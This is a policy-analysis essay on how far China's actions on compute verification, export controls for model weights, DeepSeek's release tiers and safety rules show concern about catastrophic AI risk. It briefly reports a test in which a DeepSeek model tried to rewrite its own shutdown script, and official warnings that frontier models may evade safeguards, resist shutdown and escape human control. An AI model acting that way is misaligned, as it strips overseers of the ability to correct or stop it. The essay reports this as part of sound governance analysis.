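The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses these difficulties with much lower limits. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. It would also ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Accepting these limits would be a very large sacrifice for China, because DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is already above the proposed training limit.

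### What the checks would cost Beijing

Washington could use a complete declaration to judge how well its export controls are working. American officials now rely on estimates such as Epoch AI's. An exact count by chip type and owner would show them which Chinese companies were short of hardware and which had found ways round the rules.

Smuggled chips make verification harder for Beijing to accept. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported in November that authorities were scrutinising the alleged smuggling of top-end chips after Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, resigned. If such chips are in Chinese data centres, Beijing would have to incriminate the buyers or submit a false list. An amnesty for every chip declared at the start would make an honest declaration easier, but Washington would be rewarding the smugglers.

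China would face a similar choice over military sites. It could list them, which would help an enemy find targets and guess how the Chinese military uses AI, or it could exempt them. Exempting just 3 per cent of the 1.12 million chips would be enough to cover the 30,000 in the example, so other governments would have good reason to object even if China did not intend to cheat.

Foreign inspection also sets a precedent that Beijing may not want. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which China belongs, allows inspections of any facility in a member state at short notice, and the state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has requested such an inspection. But under an AI agreement that depended on surprise visits, inspectors would have to go inside ordinary buildings, because they could not rely on satellites to find a small data centre. China might then find it harder to refuse foreign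 inspectors in other fields.

Chinese companies would worry about losing their secrets. The methods that make one model better than another may fit on a page. Scher observes that such knowledge is hard to protect because the pieces are so small, and an inspector who has read the training code could remember them. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their draft agreement risks leaking sensitive information.

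Whistleblowing needs no equipment, but it may be the most politically difficult layer of verification for China to accept. Scher proposes anonymous channels, financial rewards and asylum for informants and their families. The Communist Party would have to let Chinese citizens report state projects to foreigners and protect those who did. A government seems unlikely to agree to this just to improve its image, but even a very worried Chinese leadership would probably refuse.

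Beijing may also suspect that proposals for declaring compute are a covert way to contain China's rise, as Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. China appears to be racing to match American nuclear forces before discussing limits on them, and Kimmel expects it to take the same approach to AI. If this is right, a refusal to declare chips while China is behind would be weak evidence that its leaders don't worry about catastrophe.

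### What Beijing would get in return

A government that cared nothing for the risk might still agree to inspections if the United States accepted them too, in the hope of an American slowdown. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, that he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Chinese consent to inspections would weaken that objection. There is also pressure within the American industry for a slower pace. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked their government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants Washington to use the Dialogue to prepare verification measures.

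If the United States and China both slow down, the country with less computing power gains more. Scher and colleagues want the United States to sign the agreement they propose, but they list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks. China's signature would therefore be weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than the agreement's strict terms suggest.

Beijing would also get a look at American facilities. Inspectors at a data centre in Texas, for example, would see how the most advanced clusters fit together, and their reports would interest Chinese engineers. Former American officials told Chow that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026), and Beijing can expect to learn something in return. Negotiations can be useful even if they make no progress. Kimmel notes that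 either side may want them in order to look like a responsible power or to delay binding rules.

On the invented scale from the previous section, a concerned government accepts a cost of up to 9, and one that is only positioning itself accepts up to 4. Suppose that inspections in China cost Beijing 8. If China alone opens its sites, only the concerned government accepts. Now suppose that the United States opens its sites too, and that seeing them and the prospect of a slower rival are together worth 5 to either government. The limits rise to 14 and 9, so both accept, and China's agreement no longer shows whether its government is concerned.

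One-sided checks are a better test of concern only if China accepts them. If American companies were not inspected, checking Chinese ones might reduce the danger very little, and Baker and colleagues warn that with some risks, a state that complies alone puts itself at a disadvantage and gains almost nothing. If the reduction in risk were worth only 3 to the concerned government instead of 6, its limit would fall from 9 to 6 and even that government would refuse. An analyst should therefore give great weight to Chinese acceptance of one-sided checks and almost none to a refusal.

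Any real agreement would probably be reciprocal, so the terms China asks for could help show its motives. If it mainly wants to see inside American data centres, it should press for visits and documents, but if it mainly wants reassurance, it should be satisfied with devices that report only whether the other side is complying. China could also open a site to inspection first and invite the United States to follow, even though it would initially gain only praise.

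### What Chinese experts have said

No official Chinese position on foreign checks of computing power or training runs appears to be public. Some Chinese scholars support verification in principle. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for "trust, but verify" in Dong (2026), *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong concedes that even a sincere safety pledge does little to reassure Washington without outside verification, and calls for continuous, independent checks that rival states design together. These would include third-party tests before a model's release and tamper-evident records of what it does afterwards, with cryptography to hide its weights and data.

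Dong's proposal concerns the behaviour of finished models. It does not mention counting China's chips or visiting its data centres, which would be bigger concessions for Beijing. Dong also complains that American safety standards protect American companies and make export controls look legitimate, so any system Washington designed alone would probably meet the same objection.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors published on 24 November, distinguishes three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It presents this work as preparation for more capable AI systems and says that practical arrangements will require more research and engagement with public authorities. The paper is evidence that Chinese experts can work openly with foreigners on the subject, but it doesn't commit any ministry.

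A practical obstacle is that China has no obvious agency to take charge of verification. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that several ministries and the internet regulator share supervision of AI, and that China has no specialised body like the American centre for testing AI models. Appointing an agency with the authority to demand data from companies and pass it on to foreigners would be a modest sign that Beijing took verification seriously.

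### Smaller steps that would still be informative

Full verification is a long way off. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had experience of talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for the Dialogue. They thought progress was more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. In The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts in the two governments instead. China could still take some smaller steps towards verification.

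China could try out the checks at one civilian data centre. China and the United States have shared a technical site before, a nuclear security centre that they jointly opened outside Beijing ten years ago, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Strategic competition has since derailed the official cooperation, although experts from both countries still meet there, most recently in July. Beijing or Washington could likewise let an AI pilot lapse.

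How much a verification pilot shows about China's concern depends on the site. Beijing would give up almost nothing by opening a university cluster with a few hundred chips, so a government that only wanted to appear concerned would gladly do it. Opening a data centre where Alibaba or DeepSeek trained its best models would be a real concession. Letting outsiders try to defeat the devices and publish the results, as at Lucid's test site, would be a further good sign, as would adding a second site after media attention had faded.

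Joint work on the checking devices is easier to agree to, but it is weaker evidence of concern. A Chinese government would want to take part whether or not it was worried about catastrophic risk, since its engineers would learn how the Americans secure their hardware. Still, somebody has to do this work before any serious agreement is possible. Scher and Thiergart say that development of data centres and computing equipment that both sides trust, among other things, has to start early. If China paid a large share of the cost and built such a centre on its own territory, that would be a better sign of concern than sending a few researchers to a conference.

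A public registry of AI chips is probably the most informative of the three. China could publish it without waiting for the United States, and it would reveal information that Beijing now keeps to itself. The government could start by listing how many chips each civilian operator holds and in which province. Foreign analysts could compare the total with their own estimates, and if China reported 400,000 chips when they expected more than a million, it would face questions about the gap. The registry's value as a signal would depend heavily on whether it included imported chips of doubtful origin. A list of only Chinese-made chips would be a much smaller sacrifice for Beijing and might mainly advertise the domestic industry.

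## Withholding the weights of the most capable models

A chip registry would show how much computing power China has, but nobody needs a large cluster to misuse a model whose weights are public. A company that offers its model only through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model) can monitor users, filter dangerous answers and close abusers' accounts. These safeguards run on the company's servers, so they don't protect copies that other people run once the weights are published, and the company can't undo publication.

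Hackers already seem to take advantage of this. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In an outside test described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a provider's filters cut the rate at which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script from 40 per cent to 12 per cent. The cost of hardware gives some protection, since the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, but a state or a rich criminal group could buy the equipment or rent the chips.

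### What China gains by publishing

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains why Beijing has been slow to close China's models. DeepSeek's open release in January 2025 showed that China was less far behind than most of the world had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models then put Chinese technology into workflows in many countries. Foreigners who build on it may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies. Startups that publish their weights gain attention from investors and engineers. Publishing also saves scarce chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware and developers can keep their chips for training the next ones.

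Chinese experts have called openness a way around American restrictions. Wu's article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (2025), credits DeepSeek with breaking the blockade on high-end computing power through low-cost training, and with letting every industry install the model itself. An April 2025 policy brief on a Commerce Ministry website, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次” 应借助开源顺势推动AI 普惠化平权化发展*, urged China to use the open-source trend to spread AI. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support has played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open-weight models but is not guaranteed to continue.

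All this would make withholding weights costly, but some Americans would welcome it, so Beijing could expect some diplomatic credit. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and calls China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat to US national security.

### Announcement 48, clause by clause

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or allows only with a licence. It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), counts 6 bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI technologies.

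The AI export ban most relevant to catastrophic risk covers systems that generate malicious code and alter it to escape detection, if they meet certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, also lists bans on exporting models trained on China's "core data", agents for highly sensitive settings and some systems for verifying whether media are authentic. Outside AI, one of the biomedical bans addresses mass harm. It covers techniques for making pathogens more dangerous by genetic modification or repeated passage through hosts.

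The licence list is more mixed. It includes AI that finds software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders can use, but also voiceprint recognition, translation between Chinese and minority languages, chip design, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. Models trained on "important data" need a licence unless such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets several safety conditions.

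The clause on large models covers the weights, saved intermediate versions, source code, architecture and methods for faster training or operation. A model needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, as the individual weights are also called
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export

ChinaTalk explains that a model can rank in the top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. A model could therefore need a licence because it is popular, or even because it is unusually safe. The draft doesn't name a ranking body.

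Only the registration duty, the example of a sunk cost above, took effect immediately. It lasts until the revised catalogue is in force. Exporters must register when they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or let a foreigner take control of its owner, and the ministry can add other cases. They have to name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The form also covers exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source release. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration.

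The draft does not cover most foreign use of Chinese models. According to Xinhua's report of the ministry's answers to journalists, a company needs no licence to serve foreigners through an API, an app or a website, or to put a light version of its model on their devices. It does need one to install a restricted model on a customer's own computers abroad. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the ministry promises automatic licences for publishing new technology, with approval almost as soon as the applicant files.

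Under these exemptions, an Alibaba engineer who installed a restricted model for one bank in Singapore would need an ordinary licence, while Alibaba could publish the same weights for the whole world with an automatic one. If the ministry feared misuse above all, it would treat publication more strictly than a sale to an identified customer. The draft does the reverse, so its clause on large models fits a desire to protect Chinese business much better than a fear of misuse.

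Still, the automatic licence is a form of control, because the ministry would learn of each important release and could later start refusing some. The exemptions are also provisional, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on them until the final rules appear.

### Which Chinese models the thresholds cover

ChinaTalk compared the thresholds with Epoch AI's estimates. As of 20 October 2026, the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the draft's figure of 10^26, and no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that figure. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, one would reach it after about 14 months. A 2023 US executive order had already used the same figure, and California's frontier model law, SB 53, uses it too. The Chinese ministries say they followed international practice, so they may simply have borrowed it.

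The parameter threshold is more immediate. Since mid-2024, four Chinese models have passed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. None of DeepSeek's models has, but ChinaTalk expects its next release to do so, along with the next releases from Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

The two thresholds differ so much because of a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of itself for each piece of text. In Alibaba's naming system, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, a token being a word or part of a word. If Alibaba had trained the model on 35 trillion tokens (an invented figure), it would have needed

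6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model of the same size that used all its parameters every time would have needed about 5 × 10^26. So the parameter threshold catches some very large Chinese models that the compute threshold misses, but developers can avoid it by building models with just under 2 trillion parameters.

Neither number measures how dangerous a model is. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters might give better advice on making a pathogen than one with 2.1 trillion, depending on what its developer trained it to do. The draft also gives developers a reason to publish models before the catalogue takes effect, because models that are already public are exempt.

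### After the consultation closed

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Soon afterwards, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended it and stressed that open-source releases would receive immediate approval. On 1 December *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note by the Korean law firm Yulchon, still treated the final scope as undecided. Two days later Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the additions as a proposal. So in early December the bans and licences were not yet law, but the registration duty was. The ministry moved faster on some legged robots, putting export controls on them around the end of November because of their military uses (The Standard, *China to impose export controls on some legged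 robots, related items*).

The registration duty does not seem to have delayed open releases much. On 22 October, six days after the duty was announced, Yuyuan Tantian, the account tied to the state broadcaster, said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The statement was evidently meant to reassure the industry, and it gave no sign that officials had examined either company's models for dangerous abilities.

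### DeepSeek's release policy

The most specific Chinese commitment on weights comes from the company DeepSeek, which published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company did not appear to have done any safety tests before releasing its V3.2 model a year earlier.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control much as safety researchers abroad do, as people possibly no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. The company therefore tests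 both, and whether its safeguards work, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model online. Before publishing the weights, it tests the model in all four areas without the online service's filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters.

The company then compares the model with others in each area and assigns it to one of three tiers. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists the conditions for each tier.

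| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval, with staged release as an option |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless the company has shown and recorded a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

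A DeepSeek committee of at least seven people has to approve publication from L2 upwards. Its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

The rules would have been stricter if DeepSeek had set the tiers by fixed levels of danger. It compares models with each other instead, so a model can move to a lower tier without changing. Suppose the strongest public model scores 60 on some scale of hacking ability, the best closed models score 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 70. DeepSeek's model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and faces only the usual tests, although it is as useful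 to a hacker as before.

A reasonable defence of this is that publishing a model adds little danger if a stronger one is already available for download. But if every developer followed the same rule, a series of small improvements could make very dangerous abilities public without any single release looking reckless. The main protection is the analysis against red lines, which works only if the lines stay fixed.

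A Chinese model might reach L3, DeepSeek's highest tier, before it matches the best model in existence. ChinaTechNews describes the comparison for L3 as the leading closed models that customers can use through an API, and American companies now withhold some of their most capable systems from general use, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether DeepSeek follows the policy. The record of the safety margin is internal, and the committee consists largely of people whose employer wants to release the model. The company will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, and can change it at any time. 刘 doubts that companies will enforce such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

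### What other companies have changed

Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. On 4 December it published the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, with about 35 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A company worried about misuse might well publish small models and keep large ones private, but so would a company that used free small models to promote a paid large one. Alibaba had also kept earlier large models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, so the decision may be a return to an old commercial practice.

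Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

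Weakening a model's abilities can protect the public better than training it to refuse. Refusals are easy to remove, but a model that has never seen material on cyberattacks first has to learn it, which takes data, skill and chips. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing such material from the training data a good balance of cost and effectiveness, though no method removes the risk completely. Removing it also makes the developer's model less useful to customers, because the same knowledge helps them find flaws in their own software.

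Ding and Anderson link these changes to the October draft and to a series of government warnings. In early November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said the country intended to build security into the development of AI. Ding and Anderson do not report any order to Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot. Officials met Alibaba and other companies in the summer to discuss restricting foreign access, so quiet pressure is possible, but the commercial explanation is at least as good.

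### Guarding assets or fearing misuse

Announcement 48 looks mainly like an attempt to guard valuable technology. Charles Li, chief analyst at the cybersecurity organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards AI cyber abilities as strategic assets. The registration duty would have covered deals like Meta's December 2025 agreement to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed that deal after a security review. In answers that IT之家 reproduced, the ministry also promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting trade secrets, but a tool for attacking power grids may stay dangerous long after a better one appears.

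Some items in the controls suggest a fear of misuse, above all the bans on malicious-code technology and on methods for making pathogens more dangerous. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code to threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity". Allowing providers to offer models through an API also fits this motive, since they can still monitor and block users, but it fits a wish for revenue too.

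China's leaders may be worried mainly about attacks on China. The ministry mentions critical infrastructure, defence industries and government networks, and a model that anyone can download could be used against Chinese ones. This motive is selfish, but it still counts as concern about catastrophic risk if the feared attacks could cause mass harm. However, an export ban leaves Chinese agencies free to develop the same tools at home. It shows that China wants to keep these tools from others, as nuclear powers have wanted to do with their weapons, but it is little evidence that China would restrain itself.

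Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are more likely than fear of political dissent to eventually persuade Beijing to close models. He says officials are probably right to be confident of their control over China's internet, where users have to verify their identity and developers build some political discipline into the weights. The government could have stopped the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so he concludes that it considered the risk acceptable. But outside evaluators rated the offensive abilities of recent Chinese models as lagging significantly, so allowing their release is only weak evidence that Beijing is unconcerned about stronger models.

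The main difficulty with the test is that withholding weights has large side benefits. Alibaba can charge for access and keep competitors from studying its architecture, and Beijing can cut off a foreign user through a Chinese company. On the test's invented scale, suppose keeping a leading model private means losing 6 in adoption and goodwill. Without side benefits, only a concerned government would do it, but a side benefit of 2 would lead a positioning government to do it too.

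One company's decision also does little to reduce the risk if its rivals publish comparable models. China has at least seven strong developers, so a worried government would want a rule for all of them. No ministry has issued one, and the companies' policies differ. DeepSeek's policy is good evidence that the company takes the four risks more seriously than it did a year ago, but only slight evidence of the government's concern.

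Announcement 48 deserves a little more weight because ministries wrote it. A government guarding its assets would be about as likely to include the clause on large models as one that fears catastrophe. A government that fears catastrophe would be somewhat more likely to ban malicious-code technology, though the ban also has obvious side benefits. If an analyst thought a concerned government was one and a half times as likely to issue the whole package as an unconcerned one, a 30 per cent estimate that the government is concerned would rise to 39 per cent.

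### A rule that would show concern

Both motives favor withholding the weights of a model that is dangerous and commercially valuable, so the models to watch are those for which the motives lead to different decisions.

| Model | A government guarding assets | A government fearing misuse | Draft clause on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very valuable, with no dangerous abilities | Withholds | Allows publication | Automatic licence to publish |
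| Ordinary, but good at designing pathogens | Allows publication | Withholds | No licence needed |
| Very valuable and dangerous | Withholds | Withholds | Automatic licence to publish |

The draft clause fits neither column well. It protects secrets in private deals, but the exemption for open source leaves publication to the companies.

A rule based on dangerous abilities would be much better evidence. Beijing could, for example, forbid publishing any model that gives a non-expert substantial help with a biological weapon or can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, whatever its size or ranking. The rule would have to apply inside China as well, because weights on a Chinese website soon reach the rest of the world. DeepSeek's policy already does part of this, since it assigns tiers by risk area rather than by overall ranking.

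The government would then have to apply the rule to a leading model, in a case where foreigners could see what the developer lost. Suppose that DeepSeek had announced an open release and foreign customers were waiting for it, but officials blocked it after a test of the model's biological capabilities, while a foreign competitor published a similar model. DeepSeek would lose users and prestige, and it could not claim that it had planned to withhold the model anyway. If the government also barred it from selling the dangerous capabilities through its API, DeepSeek would lose the fees that usually offset part of the loss. A government that was only positioning itself would have little reason to go that far.

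The loss would be smaller if DeepSeek removed the dangerous ability and published the rest of the model. A worried government should prefer this where it works, since it keeps most of the benefits of openness. Analysts would need to know what the company had removed, and outsiders could check by testing the published model.

### What outsiders lose when weights stay private

Defenders of open weights argue that publishing them can make AI safer, which is a serious objection to treating withholding them as a sign of concern. DeepSeek says that publication lets outsiders examine how its models behave, supports research and strengthens society's defences. Anyone who has the weights can test a model repeatedly, without the developer's permission or the filters that hide its worst behaviour. Through an API, testers see only the filtered service, and the company can recognise them, limit their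 access or change the model between tests.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, foreign governments would know less about how close those models were to dangerous abilities. This would make Beijing harder to judge just as it claimed to be more careful. The secrecy would also benefit China, so counting only the lost downloads would overstate its sacrifice.

The objection has limits because the weights do not reveal the training data, how the data was prepared or the training code, which Chinese companies generally keep private even when they publish a model. Independent testers need access to the weights, but they do not need them to be published, which gives criminals access too. If a test finds a serious danger after publication, it is too late to withhold the weights.

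China could answer the objection by sending the weights of a withheld model to a few outside evaluators who have secure computers and the right to publish their findings. DeepSeek's committee can already invite experts, but only when it wants their help. If evaluators abroad could reject DeepSeek's claim of a safety margin, the company would give up most of the secrecy that makes withholding attractive.

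## Binding tests before release, and reporting of incidents

DeepSeek can rewrite its release policy at any time, and no official checks whether the company follows it. A law could instead require tests for dangerous abilities and let officials block the release of models that fail. China already assesses AI services before the public can use them, but mainly to control the content they produce.

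### What the law requires now

Under the interim measures of August 2023, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before launch if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate, treats customers fairly, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into 31 categories of risk with numerical thresholds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current rules mostly address content and ordinary security problems and are not mainly meant to prevent catastrophe.

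In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University published a model that was "safe" in this sense. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that they adapted DeepSeek-R1 to refuse toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. The adapted model performed within 1 per cent of the original on tests of knowledge and reasoning. So the content rules may reduce performance very little, and the Communist Party also benefits by gaining control over what chatbots say.

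The 2023 measures apply only to services for the public, so a company that uses a powerful model solely for its own research needs no assessment. The rules also largely haven't covered the publishing of model weights, and have mainly dealt with online services inside China, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report.

Still, the system shows that China can run compulsory checks on a large industry. A regulator that can delay a chatbot over its answers about Xi could do the same over answers about nerve agents, if it hired people who could judge them. Weak administration therefore may not explain the lack of tests for catastrophic risk.

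### Official documents on catastrophic risk

Chinese authorities have written about catastrophic risk mostly in documents that companies are free to ignore. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national standards committee, drew up with the country's computer emergency response team. Its 2024 and 2025 versions cover the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the misuse of open-source models and the loss of human control. According to Actualno, the third version, published in September 2026, contains the first official warning that the most powerful models may get round their safeguards and resist being switched off. The warning is much more specific than Xi's remarks in July, but the new version does not require testing for either behaviour.

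The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 TC260 issued emergency response guidelines for companies, which define four levels of severity and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues take the plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be right, but the plan also lists network data security, and "AI security" is as ambiguous here as elsewhere in Chinese policy. In one respect the plan is better evidence than a speech at the United Nations, because it is written for Chinese officials and so earns Beijing little praise abroad.

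The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and in October 2025 legislators added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. But the law does not say which abilities a developer has to test or what result would stop a launch. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government institute, has shown what such a test might look like. In November 2025 it assessed 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and judged two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code out of a model.

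In early November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning body, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, Ding and Anderson report. Its stated aim of building security into development could extend the rules to models that are never released to the public, which the 2023 measures leave out. That month the Chinese government also warned that the most advanced models showed "signs of escaping human control" that could threaten humanity's survival, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). Beijing gave up almost nothing by making either statement, though the warning will make it harder to explain new standards that don't deal with loss of control.

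The most detailed Chinese document comes from outside government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model near a yellow line calls for more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may call for limiting its release or further development. The laboratory then applied the method in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed models in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, strategic deception and self-replication. The February 2026 update covered five areas and used more complex cyberattack scenarios.

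| Document | Force | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures for generative AI | Binding | Mainly content, fairness and reliability | In force since August 2023 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | 31 risk categories in the same fields | Issued in April 2025 |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | AI risk monitoring and assessment, in general terms | Amended in October 2025 |
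| National Emergency Response Plan | Plan for public authorities | Names AI security incidents | Issued in February 2025 |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI | Voluntary | Prevention, monitoring, response and recovery | Issued in September 2025 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | Mass-casualty weapons and loss of control | Third version, September 2026 |
| Planning commission's standards | Unknown | Safety and ethics for developers | Announced in November 2026 |
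| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Red and yellow lines for catastrophic risks | Second version published |

Voluntary texts in China sometimes become binding rules. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that an industry pledge from about 2020, which CAICT officials helped write, laid the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The numbering of the planning commission's standards will be an early clue to whether they are mandatory, because Chinese national standards use the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are only recommended.

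### What companies have promised and published

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to test their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish their safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In January 2025 Singer counted 16 signatories, of which only Zhipu (now Z.ai) was Chinese. Zhang and colleagues count 20, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, so both probably joined later.

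By late 2025, none of the three had published the promised framework. Companies elsewhere had broken the same promise, bringing the total to eight of the 20 signatories. Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In February 2026, Anthropic, an American company with one of the best-known frameworks, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

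Most of the Chinese industry made different commitments. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, promising to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The language resembles the Seoul text but includes no red lines. Singer suggests that the government, eager to show support for the industry, may have found red lines too restrictive. A July 2025 revision added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

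Chinese developers have published few safety test results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 developers had published the results of risk evaluations. They also report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability without releasing the findings. Actualno reports that in October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. That share may make the neglect look worse than it is if many of the models were small variants of one another.

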